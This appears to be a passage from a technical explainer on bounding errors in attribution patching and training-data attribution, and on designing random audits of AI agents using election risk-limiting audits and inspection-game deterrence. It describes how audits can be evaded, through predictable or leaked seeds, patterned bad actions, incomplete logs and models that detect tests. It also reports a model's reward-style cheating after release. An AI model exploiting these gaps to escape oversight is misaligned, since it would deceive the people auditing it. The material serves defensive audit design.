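3. For each node outside the top-ranked list, subtract the average change in the runs that left it out from the average change in the runs that included it.
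4. Test whether the difference is small enough to rule out a true effect of size θ or more.

Every run now helps estimate the effect of every node. The other nodes appear equally often in both groups of runs, so if effects add up, their contributions cancel on average and the difference between the groups is an unbiased estimate of I(n).

The number of nodes matters surprisingly little to the precision. Take a single pair of prompts, let p be the inclusion probability and m the number of runs, and let S be the sum of the squared effects of the other nodes in the draw. Those nodes give the result of each run a variance of p(1 − p)S. About pm runs include the node of interest and (1 − p)m do not, so the difference between the two averages has variance

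p(1 − p)S × (1/pm + 1/(1 − p)m) = S/m.

Nodes with no effect add nothing to S, even if there are billions of them. If 10,000 nodes in the draw have effects of 0.02 and the rest have negligible effects, S is 4, and 40,000 runs give a standard error of 0.01.

### From many tests to one bound

The test in step 4 is a one-sided Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have equal variances. Its statistic is

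t = (θ − size of the observed difference) / standard error.

A large t is evidence that the true effect is smaller than θ. The p-value is the chance of a t at least this large if the effect were exactly θ. Kramár and colleagues take the largest p-value over all the unlisted nodes and search for the lowest θ at which it is below delta. This θ is the upper bound on the largest missed effect.

The diagnostic needs no correction for multiple tests, even with billions of them, because every node must pass before the researcher can certify anything. The union bound is needed when choosing among alarm thresholds because each additional threshold tested is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck.

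Each node has its own upper bound at the chosen confidence level, and the diagnostic reports the largest of these bounds. The reported bound is therefore at least as high as the bound for the node with the largest true effect. It can fall below that effect only if that node's own bound does, which happens with probability at most delta.

Having more nodes still loosens the bound. Among 2.7 billion nodes, noise alone will put the largest difference about six standard errors from zero, which is 0.06 in the example with a standard error of 0.01. Adding the margin for a single test gives a bound of about 0.073 at 90% confidence, 0.083 at 99% and 0.091 at 99.9%, although the largest true effect is only 0.02. But the bound took only 40,000 runs, whereas checking nodes individually would have taken billions.

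### What the diagnostic assumes

Effects in a neural network do not simply add up. Kramár and colleagues work out the consequences when pairs of nodes interact, meaning that patching both changes the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. On average, the difference for node n is then

I(n) + p × (sum of n's interactions with all other nodes).

Suppose a node has an effect of 0.1 and its interactions with thousands of other nodes sum to −10. At an inclusion probability p of 1%, the interactions contribute −0.1 on average, which cancels the node's effect and makes it appear to do nothing. Extra runs make this worse because they narrow the bound around the wrong value. A smaller p reduces the bias. Kramár and colleagues chose values between 1% and 3% after finding that larger ones were consistently worse for locating important nodes. They did not try smaller values.

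The test also assumes that the averages are normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues report that this tended to hold in the cases they checked, and suggest that a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the runs, may be more reliable but takes more computation. The diagnostic is therefore a large-sample method, and its delta is approximate, unlike Clopper-Pearson's. The approximation matters most at 99.9% confidence, which depends on the far tail of the distribution. An exact bound would need a measure with fixed limits, such as the probability of the correct word instead of its logarithm, and would still leave the bias from interactions.

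Even a correct bound covers only the effects of single nodes. If either of two nodes is sufficient for the same job, patching one alone changes nothing, so both have a true effect of zero. Later layers can also compensate for a patched node. For a set of prompts, the bound covers the average effect, which may be small for a node that matters for only one name among many. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such nodes.

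They tried the diagnostic on Pythia-12B, for nodes outside the top 1,024 in the AtP\* ranking, and plotted the bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence as the number of runs grew. They had also measured the true effects for comparison. On a single pair of prompts, AtP\* had missed one sizeable node, and the diagnostic found it fairly early. On a set of prompts with no large miss, all three bounds kept falling as runs accumulated. For this set, the diagnostic also took much less compute than patching the top 1,024 nodes on every pair, because each run needs only one pair. A researcher who watches these curves and stops at a convenient moment runs into the problem with repeated looks described earlier.

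### Using curvature to find bad estimates

Random subsets can bound the largest error but are an expensive way to find out which estimates are wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, look for the errors in the mathematics of the estimate itself. If patching shifts an activation by d, then

error = ½ dᵀHd + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, which describes how it curves as the activation changes. Attribution patching leaves out both terms. One additional backward pass gives the first, without computing the whole matrix.

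Zhang and Wang divide the size of this curvature term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near zero suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near one means the error may be as large as the estimate. They tested the score on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, looking for estimates off by more than 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components, with 89% recall and 36% precision. Those figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged estimates were also off by more than 50%.

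Adding the curvature term corrects part of the error. For the saturated attention weight above, the curvature term is about four times the original estimate, so the reliability score would flag it. But the corrected estimate is still a fall of only 0.10, while the true fall is 0.88. A better method is to divide the shift into smaller steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. With four steps, the estimated fall is 0.95, 8% too high.

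The correction must account for the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that curvature measured across the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. They argue that this is why earlier remedies, including those in AtP\*, are incomplete.

Their main measure of accuracy is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

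| Model and task | Uncorrected | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction usually helps, but it hardly changed the result for Gemma-2-9B, and a single step made the result for Pythia-410M much worse. The shift in Pythia-410M was so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly represented the rest of the path.

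Zhang and Wang also prove an error bound. If the curvature changes no faster than a rate c along the path, the error after one correction is at most c × |d|³/6, and dividing the path into K steps reduces this bound by a factor of K². The theorem is sound, but c is unknown. When Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each path, the resulting bound held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B. The estimated bound is useful for triage, but it can't serve as a certificate, because it fails in up to 18% of cases and doesn't come from a random sample that could be used to calculate a delta.

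### Correcting estimates from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, uses exact measurements to find errors in the estimates. On many prompts, most estimates in a layer are wrong in the same direction, so measuring a small random sample exactly can show how far to shift the rest.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues made 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. They used 64 for a pilot sample, stratified by the size of the estimate, and the other 192 for the neurons with the largest estimates. They then added the median error in the pilot sample to every unmeasured estimate. This method reduced the average error by 17% for choosing the right name, 20% for matching a verb to its subject and 26% for completing a fact, compared with using the same computing time to check more of the largest estimates. It helped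 on at least 96 of the 100 prompts for each task.

Their first theorem separates the gain into three parts:

total reduction in error = benefit of the best possible shift − loss from estimating that shift − loss from checking fewer large estimates.

This identity is exact but does not guarantee that the result is positive. The probabilistic part of the theorem concerns the middle term. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nt²), the median of a pilot of n measurements lies within t of the middle of the ranking of all the errors in the layer. With 64 measurements, the pilot median has at least a 95% chance of falling between the 33rd and 67th percentiles. The theorem holds for any distribution of the errors because the randomness comes from the pilot draw.

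A guarantee about the median does not limit the largest error. Even if all 64 pilot errors were below some tolerance, up to 4.6% of the neurons, or about 650 in one layer, could still exceed it by the zero-failure bound. The reductions of 17% to 26% are averages over the prompts tested, so a large effect could still be missed. Guided-AP did not noticeably improve the search for the ten most important neurons, because checking the largest estimates already found nearly all of them.

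The pilot has to be representative. It is tempting to save the 64 measurements and calculate the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, which the researcher is checking anyway. Zhang and colleagues tried this with all 256 measurements. The table gives the average error relative to checking alone:

| Task | Checking alone | Shift from the largest estimates | Shift from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
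| Choosing the right name | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Completing a fact | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

Across three models and three tasks, shifting the estimates by the errors of the largest ones made the results worse in eight of nine settings. The errors for neurons with large estimates poorly predict the errors for the thousands of neurons with small estimates.

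If a component's estimate tends to be wrong by a similar amount each time, researchers can also use Guided-AP to measure that error on a few prompts and correct the component's average over many others. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But on the task of choosing the right name, it increased the error by 52% in one of the two models.

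Zhang and colleagues attribute that failure to how they chose which heads to measure. On each calibration prompt, they measured heads in order of estimated effect, so the data for a head came mainly from prompts where its estimate was large. Its average error on those prompts may differ from its average over all prompts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Their second theorem shows when a correction learned from earlier prompts reduces the error on new ones, but it assumes that the measurements are independent random draws from the component's own errors. Measurements chosen by the size of the estimate do not satisfy this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the experiment with the largest gains.

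Drawing the calibration measurements at random would satisfy the assumption, but many of them would be of heads that hardly matter. In the experiment, 1,600 measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads on factual completion. Even where the correction worked, the calibration took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much work as it required.

### Attributing behaviour to training data

A related problem is finding which training examples are responsible for a model's output. The direct check is to leave out an example and retrain the model, which takes far more compute than patching a neuron. Methods that need less compute, many of them also based on gradients, score every training example for its influence on a given output.

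*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual test of attribution scores, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, each often half the full set, and train a new model on each. For each subset, they predict the model's output on a test example by adding up the scores of the training examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over many test examples. Computing it usually requires 100 to 500 retrained models.

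As in the AtP\* diagnostic, each run tests many items at once. The LDS, however, condenses the results into a single average, and even that average is biased. Training the same model twice on the same data gives different outputs because of random starting values and the random order of examples. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that with R retrainings per subset, the ordinary correlation shrinks to

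true correlation / √(1 + noise ratio/R),

where the noise ratio is the variance due to retraining divided by the variance due to the choice of data. For a small image classifier, the ratio was 3.43. A method with a true correlation of 0.50 would then appear to score 0.24 with one retraining per subset and 0.39 with five. Using more subsets does not remove this bias. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset and correct for it. They also remove a smaller bias that comes from calculating rank correlations on few subsets. In one test, 32 subsets with that correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

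These corrections reduce the computation the LDS needs and make it more accurate, but a high LDS still leaves many errors unbounded. Because the LDS depends only on rank order, it would be the same if every predicted change were ten times too large. It can also stay high when the scores miss a very influential example. Suppose 50,000 training examples have additive effects and the scores are perfect, except that one example with 22 times the typical influence has a score of zero. That example accounts for about 1% of the variation between subsets, so the correlation falls only from 1 to about 0.995. LDS values in practice are much lower. Vary and colleagues measured 0.46 for a leading method on GPT-2, which is low enough to be consistent with many such misses.

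A low LDS doesn't prove that the top-ranked examples are wrong. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that a single badly scaled score can spoil the LDS, because the prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of TRAK, the method introduced alongside the LDS. It finds that treating the model as linear causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples.

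Adding up scores also misses interactions between documents. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either may change nothing, while removing both removes the fact. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on subsets of 24 groups of data, some of them redundant and some useful only together. A predictor that allowed for interactions between groups had 89% less error than one that gave each group a fixed contribution. The improvement was smaller on a more ordinary task, fine-tuning a model on facts, where the share of variation explained rose from 58% to 67%.

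For models too large to retrain, *LoRIF* (2026) recommends replacing the LDS with the tail-patch score, which tests only the top-ranked examples by briefly training the model on them. The two scores agreed well across gradient-based methods. But like patching only the top-ranked neurons, the tail-patch score can't reveal an influential example that the attribution method ranked low.

In principle, researchers could bound the largest missed influence by comparing the retrained models that had each example in their training data with those that did not, as the AtP\* diagnostic does for nodes. With 300 subsets, each containing half of 50,000 equally influential examples, the bound would be loose, at roughly 75 times the typical influence at 95% confidence, even without retraining noise. Bias from interactions would also be a greater concern than in the AtP\* experiments, because each example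 is included with probability one half rather than 1% or 3%.

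## Why the draw must be unpredictable

Because delta refers only to the auditor's random draw, a certificate about a fixed population holds even if an adversary arranged the bad cases. The proof assumes that the draw was random, so an auditor who relies on the certificate has to protect the draw.

### Why the arrangement of bad cases does not matter

Suppose k of the N cases in a population are bad, and the auditor checks n cases in such a way that every possible set of n is equally likely. There are C(N, n) such sets, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. A sample that misses every bad case must come entirely from the N − k good ones, and there are C(N − k, n) samples of that kind. The chance of missing all the bad cases is therefore

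C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

With 10 cases, 2 of them bad, and 3 checks, there are 120 possible samples. Of these, 56 contain no bad case, so the chance of missing both is 47%. This chance depends on how many cases are bad, not on which ones, so it stays the same even if someone trying to fool the auditor picks them. The same is true of the chance of drawing exactly one bad case, or exactly two, so the hypergeometric bounds hold for every arrangement, even if all the bad actions come from one afternoon or one user.

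Checking actions at a fixed interval can miss every bad one, even with a large sample. In the running example, checking every fiftieth of the 990,000 unflagged actions would mean 19,800 checks, more than six times the auditor's 3,000. Suppose 990 of the unflagged actions are bad, and the auditor picks a random starting point among the first fifty. If the bad actions are spread evenly, the sample will contain about 20 of them. But if the agent's work repeats every fifty steps and all the bad actions fall at the same step in the cycle, the sample has a 98% chance of missing all 990. A random sample of the same size would miss them all about twice in a billion draws.

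Checking every fiftieth action from a random starting point gives each action a 2% chance of being checked, as does drawing 2% of actions at random. But the first method allows only 50 possible samples, one for each starting point, and a pattern in the agent's work can make nearly all of them misleading.

### Conditions on the draw

The formula assumes that the set of bad cases is fixed before the draw and that the auditor sees exactly the cases drawn. Meeting both assumptions in practice requires five things.

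1. Every output is final before the draw. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, advise election officials to wait until all results are irrevocably committed before they generate any random numbers. The numbering of the cases has to be final as well, because a draw only produces numbers.

2. Nobody can predict the draw before then. Partial knowledge can be enough to ruin it. If an adversary knew of 99,000 actions that the auditor would never select, all 990 bad actions could be among them, and the chance of missing them would be 100% instead of about 5%.

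3. The system runs the same way in checked cases as in all others. This follows automatically if the draw comes last. If reviewers watch some sessions live, the agent must have the same instructions and tools in those sessions as in the rest. And if reviewers find a bad action and repair the damage, the action still counts as bad.

4. Reviewers check every case in the sample, unaltered. They can't swap a long transcript for a shorter one. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, warn of a less obvious mistake. Auditors often sort their sample by precinct to save time, but they must then finish the whole batch before deciding whether to stop, or the precincts at the front of the pile will count for too much.

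5. A case that reviewers cannot find counts as a failure. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, prove that an election audit keeps its guarantee if auditors treat each ballot they draw but cannot find as the worst possible ballot. They need not assume anything about missing ballots that they did not draw.

When verdicts are yes or no, the rule for missing cases works because relabelling every missing case as bad can't lower the number of bad cases. Any valid upper limit on the new number is therefore also an upper limit on the true one.

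A recount of the 2004 presidential election in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, led to a criminal case over how workers chose a sample. State law required each county to pick 3% of its ballots at random and count them by hand. If two such counts differed from the machine count, the county had to recount every ballot by hand (Salon, 2007). Prosecutors accused election workers of secretly counting ballots beforehand and then using precincts they knew would match. The state argued that this would have spared them a long hand count, and a jury convicted two of them (court record in Election Law @ Moritz, *State v. Maiden*, 2007). The case ended later that year with no-contest pleas and probation, without any admission of wrongdoing (Turner, *Elections board workers take plea deal*, 2007). If workers choose a sample because it matches, the match is no evidence about the other 97% of the ballots, even if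 nobody wanted to change the result.

### Real use and staged tests

If an auditor chooses which cases to check only after the work is finished, the system cannot selectively behave better in those cases. A staged test, by contrast, differs from real use from the start. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that all 12 models they examined could tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use well above chance. More realistic tests can only partly solve this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in deployment, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

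Before releasing a model, a developer has no real use of it to sample, but can approximate it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model and had the new model write the next reply. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the rate in these replies was within a factor of two to five of the rate after release.

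The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. For a form of cheating that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. A larger sample would only have tightened the bound on the simulated rate, which was about 21 times too low. After release, the developer can avoid this problem by sampling the new model's own conversations.

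### Risk-limiting audits

Election officials have the most fully developed procedure for meeting these conditions. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they check by hand whether the voting machines reported the right winner. Lindeman and Stark define the audit's *risk limit*, which corresponds to delta, as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever the cause.

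Officials begin the audit by securing the paper ballots and recording how many are in each box or batch in a list called the manifest. They also report the machine results. They wait until this is done to generate a *seed*, a random number from which a computer program calculates the whole sample. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania's election audit starts with a roll of the dice* (2023) describes state officials rolling 20 ten-sided dice and entering the digits into the audit software.

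The program turns the seed into a list of ballot numbers, and the manifest shows where each ballot is. If three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, for example, number 254 is the 24th ballot in the second batch. Anyone who knows the seed and the program can repeat the calculation and confirm that officials pulled the right ballots.

In the simplest version, auditors then read ballots one at a time and keep a running score. Suppose the machines gave the winner 60% of the valid votes and the risk limit is 10%. The score starts at 1. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies it by 1.18, and each valid vote for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. These factors are twice 59% and twice 41%, which allows for a winner's share one point below the reported 60%. If the score rises above 9.9, the auditors confirm the result. If it falls below 0.011, they count every ballot by hand.

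This is the betting test described earlier, in which the auditor bets 18% of their wealth against the claim that the contest was a tie. If it was a tie, the score has at most about a one in ten chance of ever reaching 9.9. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) notes that, of all the wrong outcomes, a tie is the hardest to distinguish from the announced one, so the risk is no higher if the reported winner lost.

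If the first 14 ballots are all for the reported winner, the score is 10.15 and the audit is over. Votes for other candidates make it longer:

| Votes for other candidates | Total ballots needed to confirm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 58 |
| 40 | 102 |

The audit examines an average of 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. If the sample splits evenly, the score falls below 0.011 after about 270 ballots and the full count begins.

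If a full hand count differs from the machine result, the hand count replaces it. Auditors may stop sampling at any point and count every ballot. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) explains that anything that makes a full count more likely cannot increase the risk. An audit of this kind can therefore waste work on a correct result, but it cannot overturn one unless the hand count is wrong.

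Another version compares the machine's reading of each sampled ballot with a human's, which is closer to spot-checking an AI monitor. Lindeman and Stark describe such an audit in Merced County, California, after a 2011 mayoral race with a reported margin of 194 votes. The county's voting system could not report how it had read individual ballots, so a graduate student used his own software to interpret images of all 7,120. The organisers posted these interpretations online before the audit so that anyone could verify that they did not change. Four people then supplied two digits each for the seed.

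Auditors pulled 198 ballots, and every one matched the machine's reading. That was enough to confirm the winner at a 10% risk limit, although the margin was only 2.7% of the ballots cast. An audit that ignored those readings would have needed thousands of ballots for a race that close.

### What an agent's log may lack

An auditor of AI agents can copy most of this procedure but has no equivalent of the paper ballot, which a voter marks or can at least inspect, and which no software can change afterwards. Lindeman and Stark write that without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater".

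Software produces an agent's log. If the log omits an action, the auditor can never draw it, and if the log describes an action wrongly, the reviewer judges the wrong description. A developer can reduce these risks by recording actions on a separate system that the agent cannot write to. Even then, nobody knows what the log should show in the way a voter knows what their ballot should show.

The auditor also needs an independent count of the actions. Bañuelos and Stark's rule for missing ballots works only with an upper bound on the number cast, which election officials can get from signatures in the poll books. For an agent, the equivalent might be a counter on the machine that executes its commands.

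Suppose the log contains 990,000 unflagged actions, but the counter shows there may have been 991,000. The auditor draws from 991,000 numbers and treats any number without a record as a bad action. A sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000 numbers without a record, and one is enough to prevent a certificate of "below 0.1%", even if every recorded action is harmless. This is reasonable, since all 1,000 missing actions could have been bad.

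In an election, officials can also, as a last resort, count every ballot by hand and correct the result before anyone takes office. Nobody is likely to review 990,000 agent actions, and a full review could not undo the harm from those already taken. A team auditing an agent therefore has to decide beforehand what to do if it cannot issue a certificate, such as withdrawing some of the agent's permissions.

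The team should also expect to need larger samples than election audits do. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots out of 13.7 million could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California. So few would be enough because he won comfortably, with 61% of the vote. Showing that fewer than one action in a thousand is bad takes 2,995 checks that find no bad actions.

### Software seeds and convenience samples

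In a real audit, an engineer is more likely to call a standard random-number function than to roll dice, and to apply it to whatever logs are easiest to get. Both habits can undermine a certificate, but only the choice of random-number source is easy to fix.

*Random Sampling* (Stark and Ottoboni, 2018) reports flaws in the random-number functions of several common statistical packages. A generator with a 32-bit state can produce at most 4.3 billion different samples. There are 10.3 billion ways to choose 10 cases from 50, so more than half of those samples can never occur. In one version of the programming language R, whole numbers drawn from a range of about 1.7 billion were even only 40% of the time.

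That second flaw would hardly matter in an audit of 990,000 actions, because it would change the chance of drawing any particular action by less than one part in two thousand. Predictability is a greater concern. Stark and Ottoboni note that someone who sees a fairly small amount of a standard generator's output can predict the rest. Insiders can also tamper with a generator. In 2017 a former security director of the US Multi-State Lottery Association admitted to writing one whose winning numbers he could predict.

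Stark and Ottoboni recommend generators based on a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns any input into a string of digits that looks random and that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. The auditor rolls a ten-sided die 20 times to get a seed, combines the seed with 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, and applies the function to each combination. Twenty rolls allow only 10^20 seeds, far fewer than the number of possible samples of 3,000 actions, so the formula for the chance of missing every bad case no longer holds exactly. The guarantee now also depends on nobody being able to find a usable pattern in the function's output. This assumption is mild, since online payments depend on similar ones.

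It also matters who supplies the seed. Calandrino and colleagues argue that rolling dice in public is less safe than it looks, because observers cannot rule out loaded dice or sleight of hand. In their scheme, election officials, party representatives and other interested people each roll dice in private and seal the numbers in an envelope. Once the results are final, officials open the envelopes in public and combine all the numbers into one seed. One honest participant who keeps their numbers secret is enough to make the draw unpredictable, even if all the others collude.

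A developer could do the same with a finished log. It would first publish a hash of the log, a short string that would no longer match the log if anyone changed a record. The developer, an outside auditor and perhaps a regulator would then reveal their numbers and draw the sample. Daily audits could take their seeds from a *randomness beacon*, a public service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. Each day's log would have to be final before that day's number appeared.

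Some checks have to happen while the agent is working, when a public seed would reveal the draw too early. For these, the auditor can use a *committed seed*. At the start of the week, the auditor chooses a long secret seed and publishes only its hash. The seed determines which actions are reviewed as they arrive. At the end of the week, the auditor reveals the seed, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash and produced the selections. This prevents the auditor from choosing convenient cases after seeing them. However, the draw is still predictable to anyone else who learns the seed during the week, and the hash check can't detect such a leak.

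Even an unpredictable seed cannot make a sample represent cases missing from the list it was drawn from. Williams and colleagues drew conversations uniformly at random, but their list left out business customers, employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, the coding product Codex, traffic from developers' own software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. They state that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. An auditor in the same position can honestly limit the certificate to that traffic, but this may exclude the uses that people worry about most. The alternative is to count every excluded case as a failure. If the list omits 10% of all cases, the certified limit on the overall failure rate could then be no lower than 10%.

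Such an audit is also hard for outsiders to verify. Members of the public can often watch officials examine ballots, which carry no names, but agents' logs contain private conversations and commercial secrets. Outsiders could confirm which record numbers the draw selected, but they would have to trust someone else's account of what those records contained. A published hash can prove that the log has not changed since the hash was published, but not that the log was complete and accurate to begin with.

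## How often to check when the system responds to being checked

Checks can deter bad behaviour as well as measure it. Certification depends mainly on the number of actions checked, but deterrence depends on the share checked, which is the chance of catching any given bad action. In the running example, 3,000 clean checks certify a miss rate below 0.1%, but they cover only 0.3% of the unflagged actions, so the system would still gain from a bad action on average unless the penalty was more than 330 times the gain. If 10 out of 100 actions are checked, a penalty a little over ten times the gain is enough to deter, but ten clean checks leave open the possibility that about a quarter of the actions are bad.

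### Becker's calculation

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to a 1968 essay by Gary Becker, later reprinted in a book. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better by it than by their alternatives. For someone who is neutral about risk, an offence pays if

gain > chance of punishment × penalty.

A 50% chance of a $200 fine and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine therefore deter equally well, since both cost the offender $100 on average. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs little, so the cheapest policy would seem to be to catch very few offenders and punish them severely.

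Becker did not think this was generally the best policy. Judges' experience and crime statistics suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, this means offenders like risk, and the best policy then combines a moderate chance of conviction with a moderate penalty. He also mentioned that juries may be unwilling to convict.

Severe penalties can have other drawbacks. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) consider a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. High fines for violations can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity, so their model subtracts more from the hospital's payoff when the penalty is higher.

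### Good behaviour removes the reason to inspect

Becker's calculation takes the chance of punishment as given, but inspectors also respond to incentives. Economists study the two sides together in the *inspection game*. The version in Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, concerns theft. A thief gains 5 points and loses 25 if inspected. An inspection costs the inspector 5 and earns 10 if it uncovers a theft. In each cell, the first number is the payoff of the person who may steal and the second is the inspector's:

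| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | −20, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Do not steal | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the other player does better by not stealing. Once theft stops, the inspector loses 5 points by inspecting and finds nothing, so the inspector does better by not inspecting. The other player then gains by stealing, which makes inspection worthwhile again.

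The only equilibrium is one in which both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. If a share s of people steal, an inspection earns 10s − 5 on average, which is zero when s is 50%. If the chance of inspection is c, a theft earns 5 − 25c, which is zero when c is 20%. In general,

theft rate = cost of inspection / reward for a catch

inspection rate = gain from theft / penalty.

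The penalty appears only in the second formula. If it falls from 25 to 6, the inspection rate rises from 20% to 83%, and half of the people still steal. Heavier penalties therefore allow inspectors to inspect less often but leave theft unchanged. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls this the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

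### Committing to a rate

An authority can do much better by announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it. If it inspects 21% of people in the example above, a thief loses a quarter of a point per theft on average, so theft stops. The authority carries out almost the same number of inspections as in the equilibrium, where half of the people steal.

This is why Blocki and colleagues have the auditor commit to a strategy first and the other side respond. They find that the auditor does better this way than in any equilibrium without commitment. The auditor can publish the whole procedure, including the probabilities, and keep only the random draw secret.

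The checking rate can vary from case to case. If the penalty is 10, deterring an action that gains the offender 1 takes a rate above 10%, and deterring one that gains 3 takes a rate above 30%. A uniform rate of 20% would check the first kind more than necessary and fail to deter the second. Blocki and colleagues model an auditor who must divide limited capacity among many such targets, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding a nearly optimal combination of audit probabilities and penalty.

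A commitment to inspect is hard to keep because, when deterrence works, inspections find nothing, and a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews economic research on this problem. An authority that cannot commit to inspecting can sometimes solve the problem by delegating inspections to a supervisor with separate rewards, although the supervisor might collude with the people under inspection. The authority can also stage occasional violations and see whether the supervisor reports them.

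Supervisors rewarded for the number of offenders they catch may gain nothing by inspecting more people, because inspecting 80% of people when 5% offend catches as many offenders as inspecting 10% when 40% offend. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses the case where the authority rewarding them sees only the number of catches. When several levels of monitoring produce the same number, the authority can induce only the lowest of them, and a higher expected punishment can even weaken deterrence.

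An auditor of AI systems can commit more simply by using the committed seed described in the previous section. Outsiders can confirm afterwards that the auditor drew the promised share of cases.

### Experiments with people

Rauhut and Junker tested the inspection game on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz, and then some of them could steal from each other while others could pay to inspect them. Each person made 30 decisions, 15 with a penalty of 6 points and 15 with a penalty of 25. In one experiment the penalty rose halfway through, and in the other it fell. The table gives the range that covered the middle half of the rounds:

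| | Predicted | Penalty rose | Penalty fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Heavier penalties reduced inspections, but much less than the theory predicts, and they also reduced theft. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same pattern and finds that people learn slowly in this game. Penalties may therefore deter people partly because inspectors are slow to cut back on inspections when penalties rise.

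Rauhut and Junker also simulated players who respond to the rates they have experienced. When the players made no mistakes, the average theft and inspection rates matched the equilibrium, but both swung widely around it. The simulation matched the human results best when about half of each decision was random.

The effect of fines and bonuses also depends on who collects and pays them. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) starts from a standard analysis in which fines reduce misbehaviour but bonuses for good behaviour increase it. The inspection game gives this result if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses. Fines then make catching someone more valuable to the inspector, which lowers the equilibrium rate of misbehaviour. Bonuses make it more expensive to inspect someone who is behaving well, so misbehaviour must be more common before an inspection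 is worthwhile. With a bonus of 5 points in the example above, the equilibrium theft rate would rise from 50% to 67%.

Fines were effective in the experiment. *Inducing Good Behaviour*, a briefing on the research by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports that bonuses did not make workers try harder, and that employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. But the result depends on the rules. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues also ran a repeated version of the game in which employers decided on sanctions or rewards after seeing the outcome. Sanctions and rewards reduced shirking equally when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when employers could use them at any time.

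### Random review during training

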